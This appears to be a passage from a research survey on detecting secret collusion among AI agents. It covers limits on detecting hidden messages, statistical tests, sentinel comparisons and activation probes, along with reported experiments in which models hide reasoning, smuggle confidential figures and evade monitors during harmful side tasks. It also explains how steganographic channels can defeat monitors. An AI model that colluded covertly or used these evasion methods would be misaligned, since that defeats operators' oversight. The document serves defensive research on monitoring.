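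The last column below gives the recall of the best possible test in the "done" example, for a monitor that already knows which word the colluders prefer. Most tests will have much lower recall.

| Messages read | Ceiling on recall at 1 percent false alarms | Best test in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 16% |
| 20 | 87% | 32% |
| 40 | 98% | 65% |

Gaps in the log lower the ceiling. Ghanem shows that a monitor that sees half the messages gets at most half the relative entropy, provided that relative entropy adds up across messages. Seeing only five of ten messages would cut the ceiling from 65 to about 42 percent.

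Messages that depend on each other can be easier to catch than the table suggests. Suppose an agent uses two words that each look normal because each appears in half of its reports, but the two always appear together. In honest reports, both words would be present or both absent only half the time. Ten such matches in a row would occur by chance in one honest log out of 1,024. A monitor should therefore test whole sequences as well as single messages.

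If D is zero for the whole sequence, the detection rate β cannot exceed the false-positive rate α. A monitor that flags 1 percent of honest agents will then flag 1 percent of colluding ones, however many messages it reads.

### What the proofs of secure hiding assume

Several proofs show that hiding at or near this limit is possible in principle. Hopper and colleagues (2002) required only that no practical computer program could tell text with a hidden message from ordinary text, and proved that this is possible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) identified exactly which methods leave the distribution of normal text unchanged. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) explains that when the distribution is unchanged, an observer who has only that distribution finds no statistical difference to exploit.

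These guarantees depend on conditions that ordinary agents rarely meet. The first is usually a shared secret. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the monitor knows everything except a key that the sender and receiver share. Most operators don't give two agents a common secret, although agents that can read the same private file already have one. Monitors are also becoming less able to rely on agents lacking a key. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) describes work by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) in which the two sides can agree on a key through the monitored channel, although an outsider could then forge messages.

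Both sides also need exact knowledge of normal text, which for schemes built on a language model generally means the full set of probabilities from which the model draws each token (a word or part of a word). *STEALTH* (2026) notes that an exact match is hard to achieve in practice, because small numerical differences between two installations of a model can break such a scheme. Two agents on different models would have a much bigger problem. But researchers are developing schemes that tolerate such differences, so an operator should not rely on this obstacle for long.

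The sender also has to control how it generates text. In normal use, the platform draws each token at random and the agent can't control the draw, so the agent would probably need to run a separate program to write its messages. The note on strategic confinement cites preliminary evidence that agents with tools may be able to build secure channels from public descriptions. Running such a program would often leave a tool call in the log, so an operator should check whether an agent wrote a message itself or copied it from a program's output, and what the task required.

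A proof that a hidden message is undetectable holds only for the definition of normal text that it uses. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that some assumptions about normal text are unavoidable. A message could match a model's general style perfectly and still look odd to an operator who knows what the agent usually writes in that job. The proof also doesn't cover what the receiver does after reading the message.

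### Comparing messages with a reference model

The most direct test compares a message with what an honest agent would have written in the same situation. A reference model reads the agent's prompt and context and gives the probability p of each token in the message. The surprise of a token is −ln p, and the model also gives the surprise to expect at that point, H. The average of

−ln p − H

over the message should be close to zero if the agent sampled its text honestly from the same distribution.

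Suppose a token's surprise typically differs from its expected value by 1 nat, independently of the other tokens. The average over a 400-token message then has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 nats. If hidden content raises the average by 0.02 nats, the shift is too small to detect in a single message. Over 100 such messages, the standard error falls to 0.005 nats, and the shift is four times the standard error. This test detects only changes in average surprise, so analysts also compare the frequencies of words and phrases or train a classifier on known examples.

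To run this test, the operator needs the complete prompt, everything the agent had read, the exact model version, the sampling settings and the token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not supply. The operator also needs many honest messages from the same kind of task to learn how much the score normally varies.

Choosing the reference is harder than calculating the score. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual approach is circular for models' written reasoning, because the analyst must already know which samples are innocent to learn what innocent reasoning looks like. The same problem applies to messages. If training has taught a model to hide messages, a fresh copy will hide them too, and comparing the two will reveal nothing. A different model avoids this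 problem, but it writes differently for innocent reasons, and those differences also add up across messages. If honest text differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per message, the difference over 100 messages is 5 nats, which could be enough to flag nearly every honest agent.

Strange wording is also weak evidence of a hidden message, for the same reason. Anwar and colleagues reproduce some odd reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the words are a code or a harmless result of training.

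### Choices that predict another agent's actions

Hidden messages are useful to a coalition only if the receiver acts on them. An analyst can therefore look for choices that have nothing to do with the task, such as the order of items or the format of a list, and test whether they predict what another agent does next. Ghanem proposes measuring this with mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂(p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))),

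where X is a feature of one agent's output and Y is the later action or outcome. It is zero when X says nothing about Y.

In a hypothetical log of 200 reviews, agent A writes 100 comments with bulleted lists and 100 with numbered ones. Agent B accepts the work after 70 of the bulleted comments and 40 of the numbered ones. The mutual information between list style and acceptance is only 0.07 bits, but a link this strong would appear by chance in about one of 50,000 honest pairs. How strongly this suggests coordination also depends on how many tests the analyst ran. With 100 agents there are 9,900 sender-receiver pairs, and testing 20 features for each gives 198,000 tests, of which about four would show such a link by chance.

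A link between agent A's formatting and agent B's decisions may also have a simple explanation. A may number its points when it finds several defects, and B may reject the work because of those defects. To test this, the analyst should compare only reviews with the same number of defects, or shuffle A's formats among those reviews and see how often the shuffled link is as strong as the real one. If the link disappears among those reviews, the format reflected the number of defects.

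This test needs no access to either model, but it needs logs of many rounds between the same agents that preserve exact formatting and the order of events, along with a good record of the task's facts. It works best when the agents use a fixed convention, because if the meaning of a bulleted list changes from round to round, the format may no longer predict anything. An operator that can rerun the agents gets stronger evidence by rewriting the messages and checking whether the agents behave differently. Rose and colleagues look for signals between agents in a blackjack game, using the agents' activations instead of their text.

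### Comparing two readers of the same message

Anwar and colleagues use the receiver's actions in another way. They give the same text to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know any code. Let I(rec) be how much the text improves the receiver's score on some task, and I(sen) how much it improves the sentinel's. The normalised steganographic gap is

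1 − I(sen) / I(rec).

A gap of 0 means the text helped both equally, and a gap near 1 means almost only the receiver could use it. In principle, this test works even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text.

To test the idea, the researchers trained models to follow a series of coin flips while writing code words for heads and tails. A model with four code words gained 52 percentage points in accuracy from reading its own reasoning. A sentinel trained without code words gained only about 4 points, so the gap was 0.92. A sentinel trained with two of the four words gained 37 points, and the gap fell to 0.29.

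The sentinel has to be about as capable as the receiver. When Anwar and colleagues used a much smaller model on lightly encoded text, the gap was negative, because the small model had more to learn from the text than the receiver. A sentinel given more time to think sometimes worked out the code, which also lowered the gap.

The analyst also has to know roughly what the hidden message is about. In one experiment, the researchers encoded words but left numbers alone. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were enough for that, but large when the task was to determine whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An analyst who tests only for a hidden price will miss a hidden instruction to approve someone's code.

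For agents, the method requires an intercepted message, a copy of the receiver with its memory, and a safe environment in which to run both readers on a task with known answers. It fails if the effect appears only later or if the receiver recognises the test and ignores the message. The experiments used simple codes and a single model as both sender and receiver, so they support the basic idea but do not give an error rate for real teams of agents. A gap of zero does not rule out covert coordination, because hints that any capable model can understand produce no gap. Only a judge that reads the conversation can catch those hints.

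### Measuring spare capacity

An operator can also calculate how much hidden information a channel could carry. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* describes a method for perfectly hidden messages whose capacity approaches the Shannon entropy of normal text (its average unpredictability). *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports a provably secure method from 2026 that uses close to 100 percent of that entropy in practice.

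The operator measures spare capacity by running the same agent many times on the same task from the same starting point, so that differences between the outputs cannot come from the task. If a reviewer gives the same verdict in four equally common wordings, the wording has a spare capacity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A free-text comment of 200 tokens, with an average of 1 bit of unpredictability per token, has a spare capacity of 200 bits.

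Agents need very little hidden capacity to collude. Ghanem expects one to three bits per round to be enough in most of the settings he describes. Naming one winner among eight bidders, for example, takes three bits. Almost any free text can carry that much, so a large capacity is not evidence of collusion. Measuring capacity mainly helps show which channels should get the more intensive tests, and it can nearly rule out channels with a rigid format.

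The measurement also shows where the operator can reduce the risk. A fixed form with a verdict and a defect number leaves much less room for a hidden message than a paragraph does. Ghanem notes that tools also reduce this room when they accept only structured input, remove extra spaces and put everything into a standard form. The operator should measure again after making such changes, because timing and the order of tool calls can carry information too.

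### What models have been able to hide

In 2024 Mathew and colleagues found that the secret collusion Motwani and colleagues had described can emerge from badly specified rewards, without an instruction to hide anything, and can survive paraphrasing. Developers have since replaced the models of that time.

Most later tests measure whether a model can hide its own reasoning from an overseer. This is harder than hiding a short message, because the model has to work through a problem while writing about something else. *NEST* (2026) measures the two skills separately. Frontier models of the time could embed a signal in ordinary text, but every model failed on every kind of task when it had to reason and hide the reasoning at the same time. Embedding a given signal is the more relevant skill for collusion, and models had been getting better at it from one generation to the next.

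Anthropic and OpenAI have since tested for hidden reasoning in their own models. Anthropic reported its test of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). It used a method from 2025, which *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* applied to 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic took 9,000 maths transcripts from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and had another model paraphrase the reasoning. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the exact wording had contained useful hidden information, the second copy should have done worse.

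The two copies performed almost equally. *Section 4b*, a summary of the card, reports that both solved about 86 percent of problems, compared with 16 percent for a copy trained on empty reasoning. The low score without reasoning shows that the problems were hard enough for hidden content to have helped. But Anwar and colleagues point out that a code that survives paraphrasing would produce the same result, as would a code that the copy failed to learn from so few examples. The test also covers only mathematics, not messages to other agents.

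In a separate test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. The model succeeded in roughly 4 to 5 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Even at this low rate, an operator with thousands of runs should expect some successes from a model that is trying to evade the monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test with mathematics. Researchers told Astra to secretly solve problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens during a software task, and to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that checked the whole transcript for irrelevant mathematics always found it. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning in ordinary text.

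A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls that claim unjustified. The objection is reasonable, since the monitor knew what kind of side task to look for, and failing at one kind of task does not show that a model cannot do others. Another worry is that models are getting better at a related skill, following arbitrary instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In OpenAI's tests with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent.

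Models do better when they only have to hide information they have been given. In another OpenAI test, both Sol and Astra followed an instruction to smuggle confidential figures out in a document. Sol, the older model, hid the figures more subtly, and a monitor that saw only the models' actions caught Sol less often than Astra. So the newest model may not be the best at hiding information, and a model that fails at secret mathematics may still be able to send another agent three bits.

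There is much less evidence that models hide messages when nobody tells them to. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor would read it, but omitting reasoning is different from encoding it. The agents on OpenAI's message board mostly wrote in plain language. The finding by Mathew and colleagues suggests that the risk comes mainly from training, since a model penalized whenever an overseer notices collusion may learn to collude in ways the overseer misses. An operator that trains agents against a monitor should therefore keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check whether collusion has stopped or only become harder to detect.

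## Looking inside the models: activation probes

An agent that hides an agreement in ordinary words still has to compute what to write, and operators who run the model themselves can record that computation. A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which the next layer uses as input. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, each list has 5,120 numbers. A token's activation can also depend on earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a message can reflect everything the agent has read and written, including its private instructions.

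### Training a probe

An activation probe looks for a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues train theirs as follows:

1. Collect messages from runs in which some agents collude, label each message "colluder" or "honest" according to its author, and keep equal numbers of both.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each message, in five layers near the middle of the model. Each layer gets its own probe.
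3. Rescale each of the 5,120 numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two classes.

The weights define a direction d. If a new message has the rescaled activation z, its score is

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₅₁₂₀d₅₁₂₀.

If z had only two numbers and d = (0.8, 0.6), a message with z = (1.5, 0.5) would score 1.5 and one with z = (−0.5, 0.2) would score about −0.3. The first message, with the higher score, looks more like the colluders' messages in the training data.

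More complicated probes did not help. Rose and colleagues compared six types of probe on new tasks, and logistic regression came first or second for all four models they tested. On Qwen3-32B it averaged an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a small neural network, which probably overfit the training tasks.

They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it performed near chance, so a general fault in the procedure is unlikely. But colluders and honest agents differ in more than their conduct, and Mohsin and Rahman found that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude.

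### From single agents to a group

Collusion involves at least two agents, so the monitor has to combine their scores. Rose and colleagues call their framework for this HELIOS. It treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that nobody colludes or that some unknown group does, and flags a run when a group score exceeds a threshold. They tested five group scores, mostly on groups of four agents with two colluders:

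- **Highest score:** the score of the most suspicious agent.
- **Gap:** the average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two.
- **Score pattern:** a second classifier that uses the variance, range, gap and average of the four scores.
- **Sorted activations:** a second classifier that uses the agents' full activations, arranged from the most to the least suspicious agent.
- **Alignment:** the average similarity between the activations of every pair of agents. This is the only one that does not use the direction d.

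If four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, the highest score is 2.1 and the gap is 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0.

The gap can be derived from a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses explain the scores. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and colluders' scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by an unknown amount. For each possible pair of colluders, the monitor chooses the shift that fits best and calculates how much more probable the scores become. The best pair is always the top two, and the logarithm of its ratio is

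gap² / (2σ²).

With σ = 1, a gap of 2.0 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 2, so the scores are about 7.4 times as probable under the best collusive explanation as under the honest one. This ratio overstates the evidence for collusion because the monitor picked the best of six pairs after seeing the scores. About 13 percent of honest groups would have a gap at least this large.

When the coalition's size k is unknown, the monitor can calculate the gap between the top k agents and the rest for each possible k. Among n agents, the logarithm becomes

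k(n − k) × gap² / (2nσ²),

and the monitor uses the k that makes it largest. Rose and colleagues derive this version but do not report testing it.

### Why no group score is always best

An analyst who knew which agents might be colluding, and how strongly collusion would affect their scores, could use a likelihood ratio to get the highest possible recall at any false-alarm rate. In practice, both are unknown. Four agents can form 11 different coalitions of two or more, and 20 agents can form more than a million. A score that works well for one kind of coalition will miss others.

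The table below shows this for four agents with independent, normally distributed scores and σ = 1. Each threshold gives a 1 percent false-alarm rate on familiar tasks. The figures are the percentages of groups that each score would flag.

| Situation | Highest score | Gap | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One colluder stands out by 3 | 58 | 21 | 20 |
| Three colluders each stand out by 2 | 51 | 8 | 75 |
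| All are honest, but a new task raises every score by 2 | 61 | 1 | 95 |

The highest score works best when one colluder's score is enough to reveal the group, and the average works best when the signal is spread over most of the group. The gap has the lowest recall when several agents collude, but it is the only one of the three measures that still works when a change of task shifts all the agents' scores. Such shifts are likely when an operator moves a probe from one kind of work to another.

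Rose and colleagues make a similar argument about combining scores over time. The monitor should use an agent's highest score over all rounds if the agent colludes rarely but conspicuously, and the sum of its scores if it colludes constantly but the signal is weak.

Larger groups make detection harder. In a test with eight agents on unfamiliar tasks, the highest-score method had an AUROC of only 0.51 when two agents colluded and 0.63 when three did. Sorted activations did best, with an AUROC that rose from 0.64 with two colluders to 0.74 with four. These results matter because real coalitions may be a very small part of a large team. Alignment is especially affected because it averages the similarities between all pairs of agents. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out that one colluding pair among four agents changes only one of the six similarities. Among 100 agents,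 it would change one of 4,950.

### From committees to other kinds of work

NARCBench trains probes on committees and tests them on other kinds of task. The training part has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, each run with and without colluders. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver, and two members secretly favour the patient backed by a donor. The two first talk in private, then all four members debate for three rounds and vote. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination.

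The scenarios use different names and private channels so that a probe cannot rely on obvious cues. Some honest members also argue aggressively, which keeps the probe from treating forceful language as a sign of collusion. For every model, the best scores reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees from fields left out of the training data.

The transfer tasks use different kinds of teamwork: code review, stock recommendations, a software release, a knowledge base, a research report and a news article. Rose and colleagues count attempts at collusion even when they fail, as in code review, where honest reviewers nearly always found the flaw that the colluders had planted.

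The table gives the AUROC for each model on the transfer tasks and on the blackjack game described below.

| Model | Test | Highest score | Gap | Score pattern | Sorted activations | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Transfer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Blackjack | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transfer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
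| Qwen3-32B | Blackjack | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Transfer | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Blackjack | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Transfer | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Blackjack | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

A probe trained on committee debates clearly picks up something that also appears in other tasks, at least for the three larger models. But the averages hide large differences between tasks. On Qwen3-32B, the highest score had an AUROC of 1.00 for code review and 0.32 for software releases, where honest runs usually scored higher than collusive ones. The release task had only four usable collusive runs for this model, so one or two unusual runs could account for much of the difference.

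Detection improved with model size. Rose and colleagues suggest that more capable models coordinate better and so produce a clearer signal, but four models are too few to establish this. GPT-OSS-20B also has the least data, because on three of the six transfer tasks it refused or failed to collude in every run.

### Blackjack with hidden signals

In the blackjack game, two of the four players are a card-counting team. One counts the cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and the other uses it to decide how much to bet. The pair privately agrees on a new code before each game, so a monitor cannot learn a fixed list of signals. There are 20 games with a team and 20 without.

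For each of the four models, the best group score reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, but no single score did so for all four. The alignment score was almost perfect for GPT-OSS-20B, where the other four scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.77, but it performed at chance on Qwen3-32B's transfer tasks. An operator without labelled examples would not know which score to trust. The operator could raise an alarm when any of the five scores exceeds its threshold, but if each has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, together they could flag up to 5 percent of honest runs.

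The perfect results also come from few games. Even if a score separates all 20 honest games from the collusive ones, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

Rose and colleagues gave the table talk from the same games to language-model judges with different amounts of help. Each cell below shows how many of the 20 games the judge flagged.

| What the judge received | Qwen3-32B: collusive | Qwen3-32B: honest | Claude Sonnet 5: collusive | Claude Sonnet 5: honest |
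| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general request to watch for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Examples from the committee tasks | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The messages contained enough evidence to identify the colluding teams. In the fuller results, Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes when it judged the messages after seeing card-counting examples that used different codes. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports only that the same judge flagged every run when told to look for suspicious behaviour. The probes had the advantage of working without card-counting examples. Because they learned from committees, the fairest comparison is with the judge that saw committee examples, which caught 11 of 20 games without a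 false alarm.

The players' bets were another clue, because the signal receiver's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, while other players' correlations were close to zero. The receiver's correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 in individual games, so bets would be a weak test of any one game. The probes often detected teams that were failing to use their own code.

### What changed since the first version

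The first version of the paper, from April 2026, tested only Qwen3-32B. The model's best AUROC on the transfer tasks was 0.84 in that version and 0.88 in the November version. Its five blackjack scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 in April and from 0.99 to 1.00 in November. The April version also used a looser standard for collusion and excluded only 4 of the 50 committee runs, while the November version excluded 14. The higher scores in November may therefore come partly from clearer examples of collusion.

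The first version concluded that monitoring text fails to detect hidden signals. The newer results with Claude Sonnet 5 support only the narrower claim that it fails when the judge has little idea what to look for.

In the April paper, Rose and colleagues also compared how different players read the same message. Over 39 hands, the probe's average score on the signaller's messages was 0.29 in the partner and −1.41 in honest players. They took this as preliminary evidence that a probe can locate where a signal is decoded. But they averaged the scores over whole messages and did not report the partner's scores on innocent messages, so the partner may simply have scored higher throughout the game.

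### Collusion that nobody ordered

The probes were much weaker on emergent collusion. Rose and colleagues ran the review game for 480 episodes on Qwen3. Sorted activations gave the best AUROC, 0.73, and alignment reached 0.64. Three scores performed at chance: the highest score, the gap and the score pattern.

Those three scores depend entirely on the direction learned from the committees, which suggests that the direction carries little or no information about this kind of collusion. The two that did better use the full activations, but they may not have detected an agreement. Rose and colleagues recorded the activations after the verdict, while agents were reflecting on the episode. Since an acceptance makes an episode collusive in this test, a classifier could get some of its accuracy by recognising that an agent had accepted.

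Reading the agents' explanations would not fill the gap, since the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. Message sizes already reveal the rule-breaking in this game, so a probe would be useful mainly for telling whether the agents had colluded or just judged badly. Rose and colleagues say further work is needed to determine which.

They also imitated part of the Hugging Face incident, using a shared message board where one note asked for help with a task. In 1,152 runs of GPT-OSS-120B, at least two agents read the note in 153 runs, but only four agents posted a solution. The gap had the best AUROC, 0.74. With four positive cases, the standard error is roughly 0.14, so this result could be chance. The probe also came from Qwen3-32B, and they cut that model's activations down to 2,880 numbers to match the size of GPT-OSS-120B's. There is little reason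 to expect the same position to mean the same thing in both models.

### Measuring distance from normal behaviour

Examples of real collusion are scarce, so a detector that needs only honest examples would be easier to build. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present one called AcMAS. It takes the activation h at the last token of each response and divides it by its length. The average of these over honest runs is a prototype, μ, of normal behaviour. A new response's distance from normal is

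δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ,

and AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above about 0.12. When agents work in rounds, it updates the prototype after each round, using only agents it has not flagged.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents that an attacker had compromised through misleading text, altered tool outputs or false memories. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.92 and 0.95, and its false-alarm rate was 4 to 7 percent. About 50 honest runs were enough to build a good prototype, and the check added only 0.22 percent to the model's running time.

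These rates would still overwhelm an operator with false alarms if compromised agents were rare. If one agent in 100 were compromised, a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent would mean that about four in five alarms were false.

A change of task also causes false alarms, because unfamiliar work looks abnormal even when it is honest. When Xu and colleagues built a prototype from one question-answering task and applied it to agents that used tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 honest runs of the new task made no difference, but adding 200 reduced the false-alarm rate to 16 percent, and adding 300 reduced it to 7 percent. Replacing the old prototype is quicker, since a new one needs only 50 to 100 runs. Operators should therefore keep a separate prototype for each kind of task.

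An attacker who plants a false memory changes what an agent believes, but two reviewers who collude voluntarily may agree to be lenient while their activations remain close to normal. AcMAS also scores each agent separately and does not measure whether two agents are acting together. Because it updates its prototype, gradual changes that escape detection can become part of that prototype. Also comparing agents with a fixed copy of the prototype would make such drift easier to notice.

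### Access to the models

HELIOS needs the activations of every agent in the group. Developers can record them for their own models, anyone who runs an open model can do the same, and outside evaluators can if the developer grants access. Companies that rent closed models have to rely on the provider to run the probes. Unless the provider does, they will have no score for any coalition member that runs on a rented model.

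Teams that mix models cause difficulties even when every model is open. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so a probe trained on one usually does not work on another. AcMAS keeps a separate prototype for each model, and Xu and colleagues have not tested it on mixed teams. Alignment cannot directly compare agents that run on different models.

Activations need not take much storage. For Qwen3-32B, at two bytes per number, saving five layers at the last token of a message takes about 50 kilobytes, while saving all layers at every token of a five-million-token transcript would take more than 3 terabytes. An operator that has the weights can instead store the full text and later run it through the same model version to recover nearly the same activations. The operator can then apply a new probe to old logs, provided it kept each agent's complete context, including the system prompt.

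An operator should also check its thresholds when agents may know about the monitoring. When Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, the agents still colluded, and the average AUROC of the gap fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Das and colleagues (2026) in which a warning about the probe barely changed its AUROC. However, the warning shifted the colluders' scores, so a threshold set beforehand caught fewer of them.

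## Checking that a detector detects coordination and not something else

A probe may score colluders above honest agents because of some difference other than collusion. In most tests, only the colluders have received a secret instruction. A detector that recognised only that instruction would score perfectly in such a test, but it would also flag an agent that received the instruction and refused it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that refuse.

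### Agents that refuse to collude

The main task uses the 50 committee cases from NARCBench, with groups of three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B. In most types of episode, some agents receive extra private text in one of the first three rounds of debate. Until then, their prompts match everyone else's.

| Type of episode | What the chosen agents receive | Episodes | All of them vote for the target |
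| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collusion | An instruction to steer the vote unnoticed, and a private channel if there are several of them | 1,000 | 41% |
| Refusal | The same, plus a note that they have decided against it | 300 | 4% |
| Honest teamwork | An honest motive and the same private channel | 600 | 2% |
| Open preference | A preference for the target that they may disclose | 150 | 1% |
| Cost pressure | Nothing, but the chair posts a public note favouring the target | 150 | |
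| Ordinary | Nothing | 700 | |
| Lone deceiver | The instruction, with orders to act alone | 300 | 43% |
| Free choice | The instruction and channel, plus a statement that the decision is theirs | 900 | |
| Honest free choice | The honest motive, plus the same statement | 200 | |

These types add up to 4,300 episodes, although the study's stated total is 2,500. The main test compares the 1,000 collusion attempts with the 1,900 honest episodes in the next five rows.

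Agents in the refusal episodes get exactly the same instruction as the colluders, and 681 of their 706 private replies were refusals. Every instruction comes in five wordings, and Mohsin and Rahman always test a probe on cases and wordings that were not in its training data. They added these precautions because an early version of the benchmark was too easy. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it and flagged every "colluder" that had nobody to collude with.

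They repeated the main tests on 1,476 code-review episodes, in which a board decides whether to merge a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. The colluders try to get the change approved.

### Scoring after the vote

An attempt counts as successful in this study if every colluder votes for the target. A monitor that sees the votes can therefore find successful collusion without detecting any coordination. Mohsin and Rahman tried a rule that flags an episode whenever anyone votes for the target, and its AUROC was 0.990. For a yes-or-no rule that catches every collusive case, the AUROC is one minus half the false-alarm rate, so only about 2 percent of the honest episodes must have contained such a vote.

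The rule detects nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still change the decision. Testing only on successful attempts hides another weakness, because it leaves out the 588 of 1,000 attempts that failed, which an operator would also want to know about. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt between the last round of debate and the vote.

The outcome is stronger evidence of coordination in some tasks than in others. In code review, honest boards also approve some flawed changes. The same rule still had an AUROC of 0.98 on that task, but its recall was only 15 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

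### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

Mohsin and Rahman trained three probes in the same way on different examples. The first follows the NARCBench method and contrasts colluders with honest agents in the same episodes. The "hard-negative" probe was also trained on refusers, honest teams and the other honest types. The "decision" probe contrasts free-choice agents that joined the scheme with those that refused, so every agent in its training data had the same prompt.

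| Test | NARCBench recipe | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall before the vote, at 1 percent false alarms | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, without the instruction and private messages | | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, joiners against refusers with the same prompt | | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The NARCBench recipe cannot distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The hard-negative probe can, but it could be detecting a note that appears only in the refusers' prompts. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 on Qwen3-32B and 0.80 on Mistral-Small-24B.

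This test removes the private messages along with the instruction. Agents agree or refuse in those messages, so some evidence of their decision is lost too. The probe also has to score contexts unlike any in its training data. The drop alone therefore doesn't prove that the probe was responding to the instruction.

Two other comparisons support that explanation. In some collusion episodes, the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The hard-negative probe still flagged 59 percent of these, compared with 90 percent of the episodes in which they acted and 5 percent of the refusal episodes. Among free-choice agents, joiners scored an average of 4.9 standard deviations above an ordinary honest message, and refusers scored 2.2 above it. The probe evidently responds to both the instruction and the decision, but mostly to the instruction.

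AcMAS, which measures how far an agent's activations are from normal, has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues had not released the code for AcMAS, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step and registered their prediction in advance. Their version flagged 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers, 76 percent of honest teammates and 19 percent of ordinary agents. Flagging refusers is a smaller fault in AcMAS than in a collusion probe, because AcMAS is meant to find agents that an attacker has reached. But it would be unusable in this setting if it flagged three quarters of honest teammates.

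A probe's ability to separate colluders from ordinary agents is weak evidence that it detects collusion. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a similar problem with probes for prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in text that an agent reads. Message position and length alone were enough to pass the usual test for those probes.

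A detector of secret instructions can still be useful. An operator can read the prompts it writes for its agents, but it may not know that an attacker has slipped an instruction into a document. The hard-negative probe caught 86 percent of attempts in wordings absent from its training data, while a word classifier with access to the prompts caught 49 percent. A live version of the alarm usually went off in the same round the instruction arrived. Such an alarm is a sign that an agent has received a suspicious instruction, but operators still need to check separately whether the agent obeyed it.

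### How much the public messages contain

Before the vote, the hard-negative probe caught several times as many attempts as any text monitor. Mohsin and Rahman wanted to know whether the text monitors were reading badly or had too little to read. They estimated how much anyone could learn from the positions that agents take in public:

1. Mistral-Small-24B read every message written before the vote and labelled it as arguing for one option, the other or neither. Three people labelled 60 of the messages independently, and their majority agreed with the model on 97 percent.
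2. The researchers turned the labels for public messages into a record of each member's position in every round, how positions changed, and how many members backed the target.
3. They trained a classifier on these records and tested it on cases it had not seen.

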